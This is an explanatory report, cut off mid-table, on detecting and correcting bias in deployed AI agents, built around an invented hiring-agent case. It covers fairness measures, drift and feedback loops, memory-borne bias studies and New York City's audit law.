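# Correcting bias in deployed AI agents: containment, impact assessment, root-cause analysis and remediation

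## Bias in a deployed agent and the steps for correcting it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, such as rejecting a job application, approving a refund or updating a patient's record. Organisations often test agents for bias before launch by comparing how they treat different groups, such as men and women or people of different races. An agent that passes can still start treating those groups differently months later, because its own decisions shape the data it relies on or because the people and records it handles have changed. To correct this, the organisation has to notice the difference, limit what the agent may do, find the people it harmed, trace the cause, change the system and test it again. It also has to tell the people harmed what happened and remedy their losses.

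### Where an agent's decisions come from

An agent's decisions depend on more than its model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent as a language model that reasons and plans, together with written instructions, a memory that can hold earlier interactions and outside documents, and tools that let the agent change things in other systems, such as a database. Some of those tools are themselves agents. Access limits, automatic guardrails and human approvals restrain the whole system, and a log records what it does.

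The hiring agent described here is invented for illustration, as are all its figures below. When an application arrives, the agent reads instructions on what the job needs, retrieves profiles of people who did well in the post, and looks up its stored notes about earlier candidates. A second agent summarises the CV. The model uses all this information to decide whether to advance or reject the application, then calls a tool to record the decision. A recruiter reviews some of the results. Bias can enter at any of these points. For example, the retrieved profiles may nearly all describe members of one group, or the recruiter may approve whatever the agent proposes.

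The model receives much of this material as one block of text. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) represents the input as [S ‖ M ‖ T ‖ q], which stands for the instructions, the stored memories, the tool and the request, joined end to end. The agent's action is sampled from a probability distribution that depends on the whole block. So the same application can get a different decision on a second run, and a change in memory can shift decisions even when the model is unchanged.

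Several agents working together can produce a bias that none of them has alone. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for discrimination in agents' actions, cites a credit-scoring simulation that found this. Researchers know little about when exchanges between agents increase or reduce bias, according to *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

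### The invented case

The employer receives 10,000 applications a month, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. The agent advances 30% of group A, or 1,800 people, every month. Its selection rate for group B, meaning the share of B applicants it advances, starts at 28% and falls.

| Month | B applicants advanced (of 4,000) | B selection rate | B rate ÷ A rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,120 | 28% | 0.93 |
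| 1 | 1,120 | 28% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1,080 | 27% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 25.5% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 960 | 24% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 900 | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 840 | 21% | 0.70 |

US enforcement agencies have long assessed figures like those in the last column with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. An auditor applying it at launch would have correctly passed this agent. The figure for month 4 is exactly 80%, so month 5 is the first month the rule flags. The team acts at the end of month 6.

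### Disparity, unlawful discrimination and injustice

The table shows a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors. Calling it unlawful or unjust requires further argument. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how the number alone can mislead. The gap may be due to chance if the group is small, and in a large group it may come from a feature relevant to the work, such as a qualification that fewer members of one group hold. Equal numbers can also mislead, because a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that selection rates match while individuals still face different rules.

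In US employment law the relevant idea is disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but falls harder on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out how a claim proceeds under the Civil Rights Act:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
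2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A ratio of 0.70 starts a legal argument but leaves most of it unresolved. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

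There is dispute over how much weight the ratio should carry. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines (2024) generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and treat adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant. The invented agent's two-point gap at launch is already about 2.2 standard errors wide, more than chance would usually produce. A larger gap may not count if, for example, a special recruiting programme has made a group's applicants untypical.

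In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for disparate effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related. Former equal-employment officials replied that many years of Supreme Court decisions support the opposite view, the law firm Husch Blackwell reports. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points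 out. A team monitoring an agent can still use the ratio as a simple warning sign, regardless of its legal standing.

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as prima facie wrongful discrimination, meaning discrimination that is wrong unless something justifies it. Whether discrimination is unjust is a moral judgement, for which statistics can only provide evidence. For example, an employer may lawfully require schooling that some applicants never had a chance to get, and selection rates cannot show whether that requirement is just.

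### Three measures of fairness and why they conflict

Write D = 1 if the agent advances an applicant, Q = 1 if the applicant is in fact qualified, S for the agent's score (its estimate of the chance that the applicant is qualified) and G for the group. For two groups x and y, three common measures are:

- Equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = x) = P(D = 1 | G = y). The agent advances the same share of each group.
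- Equal true-positive rates: P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = x) = P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = y). Qualified people have the same chance in each group.
- Calibration: P(Q = 1 | S = s, G = x) = P(Q = 1 | S = s, G = y) = s, for every score s. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% are qualified in each group.

A yes-or-no decision has no graded score to check for calibration, so the table below uses the nearest counterpart, precision, which is the share of applicants advanced who are qualified. The example is separate from the hiring case. Each group has 100 applicants, but the base rate, the share of all applicants who are qualified, is 50% in group X and 30% in group Y. The last two rows show alternative ways of treating group Y.

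| | Qualified | Qualified and advanced | Unqualified and advanced | Selection rate | True-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Group Y, strict screen | 30 | 24 | 6 | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Group Y, lenient screen | 30 | 24 | 26 | 50% | 80% | 48% |

Under the strict screen, qualified applicants in both groups are equally likely to advance, and those who advance are equally likely to be qualified, but the selection ratio is 0.60, far below four-fifths. The lenient screen equalises selection rates, but more than half of the Y applicants it advances are unqualified. Matching both selection rate and precision is impossible here because it would require 40 qualified people from group Y, which has only 30.

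A short identity explains the pattern:

selection rate × precision = base rate × true-positive rate

Both sides equal the share of the group that is qualified and advanced. If two groups have the same selection rate, precision and true-positive rate, they must have the same base rate, unless the agent advances no qualified people. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that to equalise selection rates and precision, the true-positive rates must be inversely proportional to the base rates. If the base rates are 50% in group X and 30% in the other group, an agent that equalises both measures can advance at most 60% of the qualified people in group X.

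Adding false positives tightens the conflict. The strict screen wrongly advances 10 of the 50 unqualified applicants in group X, or 20%, but only 6 of the 70 in group Y, or 8.6%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in 2017. With p for the base rate, it is:

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true-positive rate

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier with equal precision and equal true-positive rates must have unequal false-positive rates, unless it is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how this conflict lay behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the score was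 calibrated, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also true.

For measures that cover the whole range of scores, Smola and Smola prove a stronger result. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal selection rates at every threshold, equal error rates at every threshold, and equal meaning of each score. However, a score and the decision drawn from it are separate outputs, so they can be held to different conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration from the scores and equal error rates only from the resulting decisions, so the theorem does not apply.

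*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of fairness measure on how the decision affects people. Equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A first hiring screen resembles the screening test, which favours equal false-negative rates or, equivalently, equal true-positive rates. These rates are hard to observe because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Selection rates require only the decisions and the group labels, so a sensible arrangement is to monitor them every month and have people reassess a sample of rejections when the gap between groups grows.

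Relying on one measure is risky. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study of hiring data that researchers had resampled to equalise base rates. The data appeared to reach parity on traditional measures, but audit-study data still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

### How a bias incident differs from an outage

Engineers can usually fix ordinary software by replaying the input that caused a failure, finding the faulty line and replaying the input again to confirm the repair. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains why this method is unreliable for AI systems. Their outputs vary from run to run, so one successful test is weak evidence that a repair worked, and a problem may arise from training data, retrieved documents and user context acting together, with no single defect to isolate.

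Bias is even harder to see. In month 6 the invented agent advances 280 fewer B applicants than at launch, out of 4,000. Any one of those rejections might be defensible on its own, and each applicant sees only their own. The bias becomes visible when someone adds up the decisions by group. *AIR* (2026), an incident-response system for language-model agents, checks after each completed step whether the latest action has caused an incident. This works for a deleted file or a leaked password, but a check on single rejections could pass every one of them while the ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

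### The order of work

*AIR* divides incident response into detection, containment, recovery and eradication, which means removing whatever would let the incident recur. The response to a bias incident can follow much the same order, except that recovery has to include the people affected as well as the systems. The division of responsibility below is one workable option for the invented employer.

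| Step | Question | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Has the gap grown beyond chance and beyond the agreed limit? | The agent's named owner, on an analyst's alarm | Monthly rates by group; time of the alarm |
| Contain | What may the agent still do while the cause is unknown? | The owner, with authority agreed beforehand | New limits; snapshot of the system |
| Assess impact | Who got a worse decision, and how much worse? | A review lead, with legal counsel | List of affected cases; method used |
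| Trace the cause | Which component or combination produces the gap? | Engineers, with a reviewer who did not build the agent | Replayed cases; explanations ruled out |
| Correct | Which change removes or offsets the cause? | The owner, with counsel and hiring managers | The change; the fairness measure chosen, and why |
| Retest and restore | Does the gap stay closed as the agent regains autonomy? | Someone outside the repair team | Test results; conditions for closing the incident |
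| Inform and redress | What must people and authorities know, and what does the employer owe? | A senior executive, with counsel | Notices; reopened decisions; payments |

The steps overlap in practice. A legal duty to notify may arise before anyone knows the cause, so counsel should join at the start.

Containment comes before diagnosis because diagnosis is slow and the harm continues in the meantime. If the agent kept running at its month-6 rate during a two-month investigation, it would advance 560 fewer B applicants than it would have at the launch rate. Microsoft recommends having at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. One of its examples, blocking inputs known to be bad, helps little here because no particular application causes the bias. The employer has to restrict the agent itself,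 for instance by requiring a recruiter's decision before it rejects anyone.

While the agent is not doing this work, recruiters must read far more applications, and vacancies stay open longer. If the alarm proves false, the employer has lost time but can hand the work back to the agent. A wrongly rejected applicant, however, may have taken another job before the employer reconsiders, and a new decision cannot fully undo the harm.

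An engineer who rushes to clear the agent's memory to stop the harm may also erase evidence of what caused it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises responders to preserve logs, conversation history, retrieved material and memory snapshots, and to keep a timeline and a log of decisions. Engineers investigating bias should likewise copy the agent's state before changing it.

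## How feedback loops and changing data create bias after launch

Drift and feedback loops can each create bias after launch. In drift, something outside the agent changes, such as who applies or what their qualifications are worth. In a feedback loop, the agent's own decisions alter the data behind its later decisions. Both can produce the same monthly selection rates, but they need different repairs. Retraining on recent data usually helps an agent adjust to drift, but it can worsen the bias from a feedback loop because the agent's earlier decisions have skewed those data.

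### Drift

Write X for the contents of an application and, as before, Q = 1 if the applicant is in fact qualified. Drift can change any of three quantities, and often several at once:

- The mix of people, P(X). A new advertising campaign brings in more applicants with career breaks.
- The outcome rate, P(Q). A skilled employer nearby closes, and a larger share of applicants are qualified.
- The link between features and outcomes, P(Q | X). A college improves its course, so the same certificate now indicates a better-prepared applicant.

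A change in the mix of applicants could by itself explain the invented employer's figures. Suppose the agent advances 30% of B applicants with unbroken work histories and 10% of those with a career break. If 10% of B applicants have a break at launch, the group's selection rate is 28%. If 45% have one in month 6, the rate falls to 21%, even though the agent treats each kind of applicant exactly as it did at launch. Whether the gap is justified then depends on whether a career break predicts anything about how someone will do the job.

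A change in the outcome rate is harder to see. Suppose 30% of a group's applicants are qualified, and a certain kind of CV is twice as common among the qualified as among the unqualified. By Bayes' rule, an applicant with that CV has a 46% chance of being qualified. If the qualified share of the group rises to 50%, that chance rises to 67%. An agent that still uses the 46% estimate and advances only applicants with a better than 50% chance will reject everyone with that CV, even though most of them are now qualified.

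*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes how a change in patient mix affected the measured performance of a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center used to flag patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. During the first year, clinicians had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the number rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient it was still only about 22, which showed that the model itself had barely deteriorated.

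Drift creates bias when it affects one group more than another. Fairness drift is a change over time in the performance gap between groups. This gap can grow even when average performance holds steady, and it can stay the same when results get worse for everyone.

### Ten years of surgical records

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) measured fairness drift over a decade using records of 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They used the 2013 records to build three random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race as an input. The researchers then ran them on every operation from 2014 to 2023 and compared their performance each quarter between Black and white patients and between women and men.

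Between 2013 and 2023, the share of operations performed on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Because the researchers used past records, their models' predictions did not affect anyone's care and could not have created a feedback loop.

The team kept one version of each model as it was in 2013 and maintained another. For the maintained version, software monitored calibration across all patients and triggered a correction when it worsened. There were two corrections for the death model, six for the readmission model and four for the pneumonia model. Each correction was a recalibration, which rescales the predicted probabilities without changing the decision trees, so the results may not apply to full retraining.

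| Model and groups | Measure | Gap without updates | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, Black and white | Accuracy, calibration | Stable, though overall performance fell | Little change |
| Pneumonia, Black and white | Accuracy | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Returned close to its first size |
| Death, women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
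| Pneumonia, women and men | Accuracy | Widened | No effect |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Calibration | Narrowed | Left a larger gap than no updates did |

In the last row, without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration held steady for women and got worse for men, so the gap between them narrowed. Anyone monitoring only the gap would have recorded an improvement. Updating the model helped men more than women and kept the gap open. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because the data held 1,580,989 operations on men and 158,677 on women, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflects the data on men.

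A wider accuracy gap does not always mean the disadvantaged group lost out. In 2013 the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, partly because complications were rarer among women, so "no complication" was more often right. Yet the readmission and pneumonia models caught a smaller share of women's complications than of men's, by about 14 percentage points for readmission and 18 for pneumonia.

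The researchers call the work exploratory. They made many comparisons without adjusting for the number, though they used a strict threshold for significance, and they could compare only Black and white patients because other groups were too small. They measured how well the models predicted, not whether any group would have received worse treatment. Still, the gaps changed in a large national population without a feedback loop, and routine maintenance did not reliably close them. A team that updates an agent therefore needs to check the results separately for each group, even when the update improves the average.

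### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes automated decisions as a chain. Some people from a population enter the process, and recorded features and outcomes capture their real characteristics imperfectly. A model trained on such records makes a prediction, and a decision follows. A feedback loop forms when the decision changes an earlier link in the chain. The classification covers every example the researchers found in 24 papers on the subject.

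| Loop | What the decision changes | Hiring or lending example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Few B applicants get interviews, so others in group B stop applying | Representation |
| Individual | The person | A rejected applicant misses a year's experience and is less skilled at the next attempt | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded features | A repaid loan raises a credit score, and a default lowers it | Measurement |
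| Model | The data used to train or test the model | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | Representation |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A lender charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default likelier | Measurement |

In the last column, representation bias means that the data cover a group poorly. Measurement bias means that the records misstate one group more than another. Historical bias means that the records are accurate but describe people whom earlier unfairness has harmed. Better record-keeping can correct measurement bias, such as a misleading credit score, but not historical bias, such as the year of experience that a rejected applicant missed.

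Lending can involve all five loops at once. People also respond deliberately to the rules they face. A borrower might open several credit lines to improve a score without becoming more able to repay, while a student might study harder and become better qualified.

Feedback loops do not always make bias worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends an item to two groups of users. In one run, the system began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accurate new data from users' clicks then removed the error. In another run, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to join whichever group was larger. The second group, which was less interested in the item on average, shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 and stayed near that level. This run shows that a gap can stop growing because a loop has settled at a biased level.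 Both results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they do not show how common either outcome is.

An agent can be part of a feedback loop even if it is never retrained. Each successful hire adds to the profiles that the hypothetical hiring agent retrieves, so past decisions shape what the model reads later.

A successful system can also produce records that mislead its maintainers. If a hospital's model flags a patient and doctors then prevent the complication, the record shows a patient with worrying features who did well. Davis and colleagues warn in a 2022 commentary that updating the model on such records can remove the signals that made it useful.

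### What a rejection leaves unknown

The employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so the outcome, or label, exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and it underlies the model loop in the table above.

Even if the hypothetical employer hired everyone who advanced, it could learn from only 840 group B applicants in month 6, a quarter fewer than the 1,120 at launch. It could still learn from 1,800 group A applicants every month.

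The agent's mistakes are therefore more likely to be corrected when it overrates a certificate than when it underrates one. If it overrates a certificate, it advances holders who then do badly, and the records reveal the error, but if it rejects holders because it underrates the certificate, there is no record of how they would have done. Checking how well hires perform doesn't reveal these wrongful rejections either. If 80% of hires from each group do well, the agent could still have wrongly rejected ten applicants from group B or a thousand.

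Such an error can take a long time to fade. In another of the website simulations, the system started with no useful knowledge and learned about users' interest only when it recommended the item. Its errors soon vanished for the group with the higher average interest but lasted much longer for the other group. Those errors eventually disappeared only because random noise occasionally pushed someone from the second group over the threshold, giving the system evidence it would otherwise have missed. An employer could collect such evidence deliberately by having recruiters interview a few applicants the agent would reject.

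### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically how a loop can run away. Their subject was software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. In the simplest version a city has two districts and one officer. An urn contains red balls for one district and black balls for the other, and the share of each colour is the current estimate of where crime happens. Each day follows the same steps:

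1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise add nothing.

Crime in the unvisited district leaves no trace. The run below is invented, and both districts have the same crime rate.

| Day | Red, black | Chance of visiting red | Ball drawn | Crime found | Red, black afterwards |
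|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | Red | Yes | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | Red | No | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 67% | Red | Yes | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 75% | Black | Yes | 3, 2 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 60% | Red | Yes | 4, 2 |

After five days the urn holds twice as many red balls as black, so the officer will visit the red district two days in three. Nothing in the process pulls the shares back towards equality. With equal crime rates, the long-run share of red is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 100 of each, the share will usually end near half. The result depends on the starting data and luck, not on the true crime rates.

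Now let a visit find crime 10% of the time in the red district and 11% in the black one. With r red and b black balls, the chance that the next ball added is black is:

0.11b ÷ (0.10r + 0.11b)

| Black share of the urn now | Chance that the next added ball is black |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

If patrols were proportional to crime, the district represented by black balls would get 52.4% of visits. The share of black balls in the urn rises past that figure because the officer finds more crime per visit in that district and also visits it more often, so the difference in crime enters the data twice. Whenever the urn holds both colors, the chance of adding a black ball is higher than the current share of black balls. The share can therefore settle only at 100%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it does so with certainty.

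That proof concerns the very long run. With rates as close as 10% and 11%, the mix of colours shifts slowly. An urn that started with 50 balls of each colour and followed the average path would need to hold more than a trillion balls before 90% of them were black. Over any realistic period, the starting data and early luck would matter more than the one-percentage-point difference in crime rates.

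Larger differences take effect faster. The researchers simulated two districts of Oakland, California, starting with 609 balls for one and 379 for the other to match past incidents. They also gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round, since real policing software gives less weight to old records. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all patrols there.

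Crimes reported by residents can enter the records no matter where the officer is. If these reports carry half the weight, the researchers' formula gives the black district a 53.6% share in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. In the Oakland simulation, reports reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues also recovered the true rates by discarding some records from the more heavily patrolled district, one of several sampling corrections for feedback loops. Their model assumes that both officers and residents record crime at its true rate, which is often not the case in real police data.

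In the hiring case, the retrieved profiles correspond to the balls in the urn. The feedback is probably weaker than in the urn model because the agent reads each CV instead of picking a group at random. But only applicants who advance can add new profiles. Independent assessments of rejected applicants would serve the same purpose as the residents' reports.

### When a fairness rule lowers later scores

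An organisation might try to prevent such loops by requiring equal selection rates from the start. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that this can sometimes harm the group it is meant to help. In their main example, a bank lends to people above a certain credit score. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in that borrower's score is:

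75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

The expected change in a borrower's score is zero when ρ, the chance of repayment, is two-thirds. Lending to people with an 80% chance of repaying raises their scores by an average of 30 points, while lending to people with a 60% chance lowers them by an average of 15. To find the change in a group's average score, the researchers multiply the share of the group at each score by the chance of a loan at that score and the expected change, then add the results.

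A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying (ρ = 80%). If it maximises profit, it lends only to people whose scores should rise. Requiring equal lending rates across groups makes it lend to more people in the lower-scoring group. This helps the group at first, because many people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying would benefit from loans they could not otherwise get. Below 67%, each additional loan lowers the group's average score.

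The researchers tested this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score. When the loss was ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and the harm disappeared. Equal true-positive rates caused no decline in either test. In theory, that rule could still cause harm under other conditions, and both rules could help.

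Fairness rules also do better when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because it was already lending that group too little. The model assumes the 75 and 150 points and that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, and the analysis covers only one round of lending. The result is therefore a reason to estimate later effects in each case rather than to reject fairness rules in general. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds such estimates into training, with an algorithm that seeks the most accurate model whose later impact stays within set limits.

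The hypothetical employer could make the same mistake while repairing its agent. If it restored equal selection rates by advancing B applicants at random, more of them might fail the interview. If the agent then stored those failures as evidence about similar applicants, the repair would contribute to the next fall in the selection rate. The employer would do better to look for qualified applicants whom the agent had wrongly rejected.

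### Bias that builds up in memory

A prejudiced remark stored in an agent's memory during one case can affect another. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such remarks build up over time, using 3,776 decision scenarios written for the study. The scenarios cover nine characteristics: race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. Each scenario requires a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile, and matched versions differ only in the characteristic being tested.

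For K groups with average scores s₁ to s_K and an overall mean s̄, they measured bias as:

√[(1/K) × Σ(s_k − s̄)²]

The measure is the standard deviation of the group averages, so it is zero when every group has the same average. For example, before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 80.8 to people aged 23, 71.8 to those aged 35 and 59.9 to those aged 62, so the measure for age was about 8.5.

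The researchers then ran conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, a simulated user asked an academic question, and the agent stored the question and its answer. A separate model rewrote up to 30% of the questions to add a prejudice while keeping the academic question the same. The user might complain about an older colleague who could not learn new software, express patronising concern for a group, or state a stereotype as a statistical fact. Every 20 turns, the researchers paused the conversation and gave the agent the decision scenarios. The agent could retrieve its memories during these tests but could not add to them, so the tests did not affect later results.

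The researchers tested six models with three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). Bias grew as the conversations went on, though unevenly. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed fairly stable, while larger open-weight models changed more. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, was also resistant. The researchers suggest this is because it is worse at picking up cues from context, but they did not test that explanation.

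Prejudice about one characteristic often affected decisions about others. When the researchers injected a single type of bias, 70% of the bias measures for other characteristics had risen after 80 turns. Random variation alone might raise about half of them, so this suggests that bias did spread, though not consistently. For example, remarks about poor people being unreliable often went with harsher scores for racial minorities. Remarks about age, however, often reduced other biases, perhaps because they shifted the model's focus to speed and efficiency.

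To counter the build-up, Ma and colleagues added a second model, with no long-term memory, as an auditor. It checks each memory for bias and, if it finds any, adds a tag giving the type and direction, so that the main agent can treat the passage as someone's opinion. The table shows how much the bias measure, averaged over the nine characteristics, grew from the start to turn 80 with 30% of messages carrying bias.

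| Deciding model | Memory system | No auditor | Weak auditor (Llama-3.2-3B) | Strong auditor (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

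The strong auditor cut the growth in bias by 43 to 55%. The weak one increased it in three of the six cases, so a team cannot assume that any cheap model will work as an auditor. In the first three rows, DeepSeek-V3.1 is both the strong auditor and the model making the decisions. It could evidently recognise bias when asked to look for it, even though the same material swayed its decisions. A fixed instruction to ignore prejudice was much less effective. With LangMem, it reduced the growth by 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3.

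Even with the strong auditor, bias grew in every case. According to the paper's abstract, memories are tagged when the agent stores them, but according to the description of the method, they are tagged when the agent retrieves them. The difference matters because tagging at storage leaves older memories untagged unless someone goes back and tags them.

The experiment shows that agents can absorb prejudice through memory, but the researchers inserted the prejudiced messages themselves, up to three in every ten, and did not measure how often real users write them. Several of the models are also old, including Claude Haiku 3 and Llama-3.2-3B from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. For the invented employer, the closest equivalent would be recruiters' comments in the agent's notes on earlier candidates. A remark that people from group B "never stay long" could affect hundreds of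 later applications.

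## What a fairness audit before launch can and cannot show

When an auditor tests an agent before launch, recruiters have not yet written remarks into its memory, and its decisions have not yet influenced who applies. A typical audit goes like this:

1. The organisation freezes one version of the system, including the model, instructions and settings.
2. The auditor chooses a dataset, such as last year's applications.
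3. The auditor chooses which groups to compare and on which measures.
4. The system decides every case, and the auditor calculates the measures for each group.
5. The auditor reports the figures, with the version and the date.

For the invented hiring agent, the audit report would give the launch ratio of 0.93, which is correct for that version and those applicants. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* says that fairness audits typically happen once, at deployment, and that two widely used software toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single point in time.

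### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city has enforced it since July 5, 2023, CIO Dive reports. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates it uses the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that violate the law face civil penalties.

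The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change a tool that scores badly. *Null Compliance* notes that the audits cover only race and gender, so an agent could reject older applicants twice as often as younger ones without affecting any published figure.

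Repeating the audit every year helps, but an agent that changes monthly can become biased long before the next audit. Suppose nobody had acted in the invented case and group B's selection rate had stayed at 21% after month 6. By the end of the first year, the agent would have advanced 2,480 fewer B applicants than at its launch rate. Averaging over several months can also hide a decline. Over months 1 to 6 combined, the agent advanced 5,920 of 24,000 B applicants, or 24.7%. The impact ratio for that period was 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the ratio for month 6 alone was 0.70.

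Few employers seem to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, so the low number does not prove that most large employers are breaking it. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists judgement if its output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or is used to override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters review every recommendation might conclude that its agent's output is one factor among several, and publish nothing.

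The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting reports that the comptroller found 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies.

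Enforcement may now be getting stricter. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a department with more money, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and its priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

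### How continuing correction differs

Even a well-enforced audit law gives an employer only a report, but correcting an agent in use requires someone with the authority to change what it does.

| | Audit before launch | Continuing correction |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | One frozen version of the system | The working system, including its memory, its tools and the people who review its decisions |
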